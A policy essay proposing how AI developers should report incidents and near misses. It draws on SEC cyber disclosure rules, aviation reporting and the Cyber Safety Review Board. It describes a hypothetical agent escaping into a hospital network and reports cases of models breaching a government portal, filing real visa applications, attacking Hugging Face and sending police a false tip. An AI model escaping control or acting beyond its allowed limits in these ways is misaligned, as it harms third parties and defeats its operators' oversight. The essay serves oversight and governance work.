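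AI reporting could easily go the same way. California, New York and the EU already have different deadlines, and in October 2026 a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents to the federal government immediately.

### Who needs to know what

If Birch, the fictional AI developer, were testing an agent that escaped and got into a hospital chain's network, at least four groups would have decisions to make.

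| Who | What they have to decide | What they need to know | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency responders, including the hospital's own staff | What to disconnect and whom to warn | Where the agent is, what it can reach, how to stop it | Hours |
| Other developers | Whether their own systems have the same flaw | How the agent got out and which safeguard failed | Days for a warning, weeks for details |
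| Regulators | Whether Birch broke a rule, and whether the rule is good enough | Causes, internal records, what managers knew | Days for a first notice, months for an investigation |
| Investors | Whether to buy, sell or vote against directors | What the incident will probably cost Birch | Days after the cost looks significant |

The hospital needs details that investors have no use for, such as the address of an infected server, rather than an estimate of Birch's losses. Item 1.05 serves investors, so a copy of it with "AI" in place of "cybersecurity" would mostly serve them too.

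Responders shouldn't wait for a finished investigation before reporting an AI incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of completing its investigation first.

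### Why materiality is a poor trigger for catastrophic risk

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But shareholders are not personally liable for a company's debts, so they can lose at most the $100 billion their shares are worth. Their expected loss is 1% of that, or $1 billion, and other people bear the remaining $9 billion.

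If the possible harm were $10 trillion, the expected harm would rise to $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss would still be $1 billion. Once the possible harm exceeds $100 billion, materiality measured this way no longer depends on how bad the disaster would be.

The problem remains at a larger company. A developer worth $2 trillion could in principle pay for the whole $1 trillion of harm, so its shareholders' expected loss would be $10 billion, and they would have a much better reason to prevent the disaster. But $10 billion is only 0.5% of the company's value, so the same danger would look less material than it did at the smaller company.

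The calculation assumes that someone can estimate the probability, that the disaster would wipe out the smaller company, and that shareholders care only about the value of these shares. It also leaves out insurance. If victims couldn't prove that the company was responsible, shareholders might lose much less.

A 1% chance of losing everything may still be material. SEC staff have long warned companies not to assume that anything below 5% is immaterial, and a reasonable investor might well want to know about a danger that could end the company. So a developer's lawyers could not safely dismiss the risk as immaterial. But the main reason to report it is the danger to everyone else, not its importance to investors.

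The calculation also concerns an ongoing risk, whereas an incident report covers an event. Suppose an agent's escape leads the $100 billion developer to raise its estimate of the risk from 0.5% to 1%. That increases shareholders' expected loss by $500 million and the expected harm by $5 billion. If the agent did no damage, executives could easily decide that investors didn't need to hear about the escape.

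Investors should still get a report when an AI incident is material to the company. Reports to safety agencies need a separate trigger based on what happened and what it could have led to.

### Reporting near misses

Item 1.05 requires companies to disclose a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, only if it is a material cyber incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that most policy definitions of AI incidents also leave out near misses, because they depend on harm that has already happened, and that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking them.

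In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but the form had failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems. The incident presumably cost Anthropic's shareholders almost nothing. But another developer whose models practise on copies of real websites would want to know that a model might switch to the real one.

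That month, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that would cover such events. The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without being told to, and that undermines its operator's limits or oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Actions that an attacker directs don't count as control incidents, because a model that was tricked needs a different fix from one that crossed a boundary by itself.

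Some cyber rules are also moving towards requiring reports before any damage is done. The UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025) proposed requiring essential services to report attackers who have got into a system and are likely to do significant damage, even if they have done none yet. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance research group, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, testing and a developer's internal use.

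AI incident disclosure could produce too many trivial reports, because agents often do unexpected things. The SEC dropped its plan to make companies add up small cyber incidents partly because there were so many. Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

A rule could deal with much of this by requiring individual reports only when a system gets outside the developer's network without permission or gets past all but one of the safeguards against serious harm. Developers could report other incidents as quarterly totals. The number of serious cases may be manageable. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing, and an agency could read that many short reports.

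Using the totals to rank developers by safety would be a mistake. In *Myths related to incident reporting*, Woodward (2026) warns that healthcare reporting systems mainly capture what is easy to report, with most reports coming from nurses, and that officials may then move resources away from dangers nobody reports. A developer that monitors its agents closely will also find more near misses than one that doesn't. The reports are more useful for learning how safeguards fail than for measuring how often.

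### What aviation and the Cyber Safety Review Board achieved

The usual model for near-miss reporting comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

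The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains, NASA still runs the confidential system for the FAA. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

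NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year through the system, which is good evidence that confidentiality and limited immunity lead people to report. It warns airlines and officials about the hazards it finds. It is harder to show how many crashes the reports have prevented, because aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment improved over the same decades. Since reporting is voluntary, the totals also don't measure how common a problem is.

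Confidentiality would be harder to preserve for AI. A report about a confusing runway sign could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but a report about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face could only be about OpenAI. The system might still protect an individual engineer who reports a problem the company has kept quiet. Some reporting could also be mandatory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to EU aviation rules that combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, protect reporters from punishment, and remove identifying details.

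The US Cyber Safety Review Board instead investigated a few serious cyber incidents in depth. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 with members from government and industry. Its most important report, in 2024, was about Chinese hackers who had broken into US officials' Microsoft email accounts. The board found that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and that the company had left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months. Microsoft soon tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The board's findings probably contributed, though another serious hack had also put Microsoft under pressure.

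The board had serious weaknesses. It couldn't compel companies to hand over evidence, and some members worked for competitors of the companies it might investigate. It never fully reviewed the SolarWinds attack, even though the executive order that created the board required that to be its first review. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese hacks of US phone companies.

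An AI investigation body should publish detailed reports as the board did, but it should be established by statute and have permanent staff and the power to demand records. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* argues that publication gives an investigation its greatest impact, partly because independent, reliable accounts of cyber incidents are so rare. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, proposes a dedicated agency. Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them work for developers. An agency could hire a group like METR for particular cases and give it a legal right to see evidence, so that investigators wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill.

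### When the clock should start

Under Item 1.05, the disclosure deadline runs from when a company decides that an incident is material, which lets the company influence the deadline. An AI safety rule should count from discovery, as California's does.

Experience with Item 1.05 supports requiring a short first notice followed by a fuller report. Companies typically filed within about a week of detecting an incident, but most did not yet know what it would cost. The UK government's proposal would require a light initial notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. For AI, the first notice could be a phone call explaining what the system is doing, whether anyone has stopped it and who is in danger.

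Healey calls India's six-hour cyber deadline especially onerous, and reporting takes time away from containing the attack. Early reports can also be wrong, and UnitedHealth's misidentified its attacker. But an early mistake does less damage in a confidential call to a response team than in a public filing that investors trade on. A deadline may also make companies prepare. Consumer Reports cites a survey of 650 IT professionals in which only 46% said their organisation had an incident response plan that it applied consistently.

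A deadline that runs from discovery won't help if the developer takes months to notice an incident. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, as Hoefer reports. Nearly all the delay came before discovery, so even a 24-hour deadline would have saved little time.

Developers need monitoring duties as well as reporting deadlines. A report should state when the incident began, when the company discovered it and when it told the people affected, so that officials can see which step was slow. The SEC dropped the discovery date from its final rule, but an AI rule should include it.

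### One report for several readers

Under Item 1.05, everyone, including the attacker, learns about an incident at the same time. Confidential reporting avoids that, but other companies may learn nothing. Birch could instead send one confidential report to a federal office. The office would pass the urgent parts to responders and other developers, and publish a summary later.

*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the detailed CIRCIA rule was still waiting for White House review in November 2026, so developers couldn't simply use the federal cyber system. An AI statute should itself set at least the trigger and the first deadline. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight and reporting introduced in July 2026 (*Congress moves at tech pace*), could include these provisions. It doesn't appear to have become law.

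A single office would also be a tempting target for hackers, and officials might withhold reports that embarrassed the government. So at least two agencies should receive each report. The UK government plans for reports to go to its cyber response centre and the relevant regulator at the same time.

The disclosure form can have layers of questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2022) proposes some questions for every incident, others that depend on the type of incident, and a technical section that is optional or applies only to certain organisations. For AI, the questions for every incident should include which safeguard failed and whether the system is still running. Item 1.05 has a more general requirement to describe "material aspects", and many companies answered it vaguely.

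Fixed categories make reports easier to compare and can protect privacy, which is why *Beyond Predictable Paths* favours them over narrative text in standard reports. But they are bad at capturing anything new. Sidhu and colleagues point out that categories designed before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other". A confidential version of the report should therefore include a short, plain description, and developers should have to keep the logs that an investigator would need to check it.

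Even a good form won't capture every failure. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. The developer of a downloadable model may never learn how people use it. CSET's proposal partly addresses this problem by supplementing mandatory reports with voluntary ones and a channel for the public.

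### When secrecy is justified

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement, published by Anthropic, the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact discovery timelines.

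This was the discovery of a weakness, not an incident in which an AI system did something wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body, treats information sharing and incident reporting as separate activities. But a company faces a similar choice about secrecy in both.

Secrecy about the methods seems justified here because they would be very useful to an attacker, and organisations don't need them to protect themselves. They can move to newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics. Moving will also take time. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and many organisations will probably take longer.

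The case for secrecy is weaker after an agent escapes from a test. Other developers may need to know how it got out before they can check their own test environments, and they can often fix them in days. A company that wants to withhold a detail should have to explain why the people at risk can protect themselves without it.

Withholding information about the cryptography findings has drawbacks too. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies named no affected algorithm. Three federal agencies had said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency, one of the three, described "a significant threat" in a separate notice. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. Without the discovery dates, outsiders also can't check how promptly the companies told the government.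 An independent reviewer could check the dates without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

The SEC's rule offers a partial model, because a company needs outside approval to delay disclosure. The original proposal had no exception for active law enforcement investigations. *‘Cyclops Blink’ Shows Why the SEC’s Proposed Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule Could Undermine* (Hondagneu-Messner, McInerney and Raul, 2022) criticised this omission as a threat to national cybersecurity. The final version lets the Attorney General approve delays, and AT&T obtained two in 2024 before it announced the theft of its customers' call records.

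An AI rule should copy the requirement for outside approval of delays, but not the SEC's normal limit of 120 days. A 120-day delay starting on December 5, 2026 would end on April 4, 2027, possibly before Anthropic and OpenAI had finished protecting their own systems. Officials could instead renew a delay every 60 days, giving written reasons each time. The delay should apply only to publication. A developer should never be able to postpone its confidential report by claiming that the subject is too sensitive.

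### Protecting candid reports

A useful report explains what failed and what engineers knew beforehand. As Hoefer points out, those facts would be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies that expect this will have their lawyers remove anything candid.

Several proposals would therefore give developers some legal protection. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which shield a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, pairs safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

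Legal protection for incident reports could let a careless developer escape responsibility by filing one. CIRCIA largely avoids this by protecting the report but not the underlying facts. Once its reporting requirement takes effect, plaintiffs won't be able to use a company's report as evidence, but they can still seek documents the company created for other reasons.

Suppose Birch reports that it knew in March about the flaw an attacker used in September. Under a rule like CIRCIA's, the victims couldn't use that report in court. They could still demand the outside evaluator's letter from March, and Birch's shareholders could still use board minutes to show that the directors had read it. Being candid with the government would therefore do Birch little harm, but it wouldn't excuse the directors for ignoring the warning. Congress could offer more protection for near misses, where there are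 no victims to compensate, and withdraw it from companies that report late or lie.

### A yearly statement about the board

Item 106 is worth copying for AI, with changes. It probably led many more companies to disclose who briefs their directors, though the descriptions were hard to tell apart.

The banking groups in SIFMA's letter fear that such rules turn security into paperwork. They quote the Trump administration's March 2026 warning against reducing cyber defence to a "costly checklist" and argue that Item 106 encourages companies to recite their frameworks and committees. An AI rule that required companies to disclose whether they had a safety committee would encourage the same recitation.

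AI disclosure rules would work better if they asked for facts that differ between companies. A developer could disclose how many control incidents and serious near misses its board heard about during the year, how long the slowest report took to reach a director, when someone last tested an emergency shutdown, and whether a board committee had delayed a release. Companies may try to improve these numbers by defining incidents narrowly, so regulators should set the definitions and sometimes check the answers against internal logs. The details of individual safeguards can stay in the confidential version.

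The groups would prefer companies to disclose AI and cyber risks under general securities law whenever those risks are material. That is reasonable for investors, and the SEC may not need an AI version of Item 1.05. But general securities law wouldn't make a private developer such as OpenAI file these reports, and it doesn't require any company to consider harm to outsiders except as it affects investors. A safety statute should therefore cover developers based on the models they build, whether or not they have public shareholders. The groups also say that companies should share operational security details with regulators confidentially, and most of what a safety agency needs to know about an AI incident is that kind of information.
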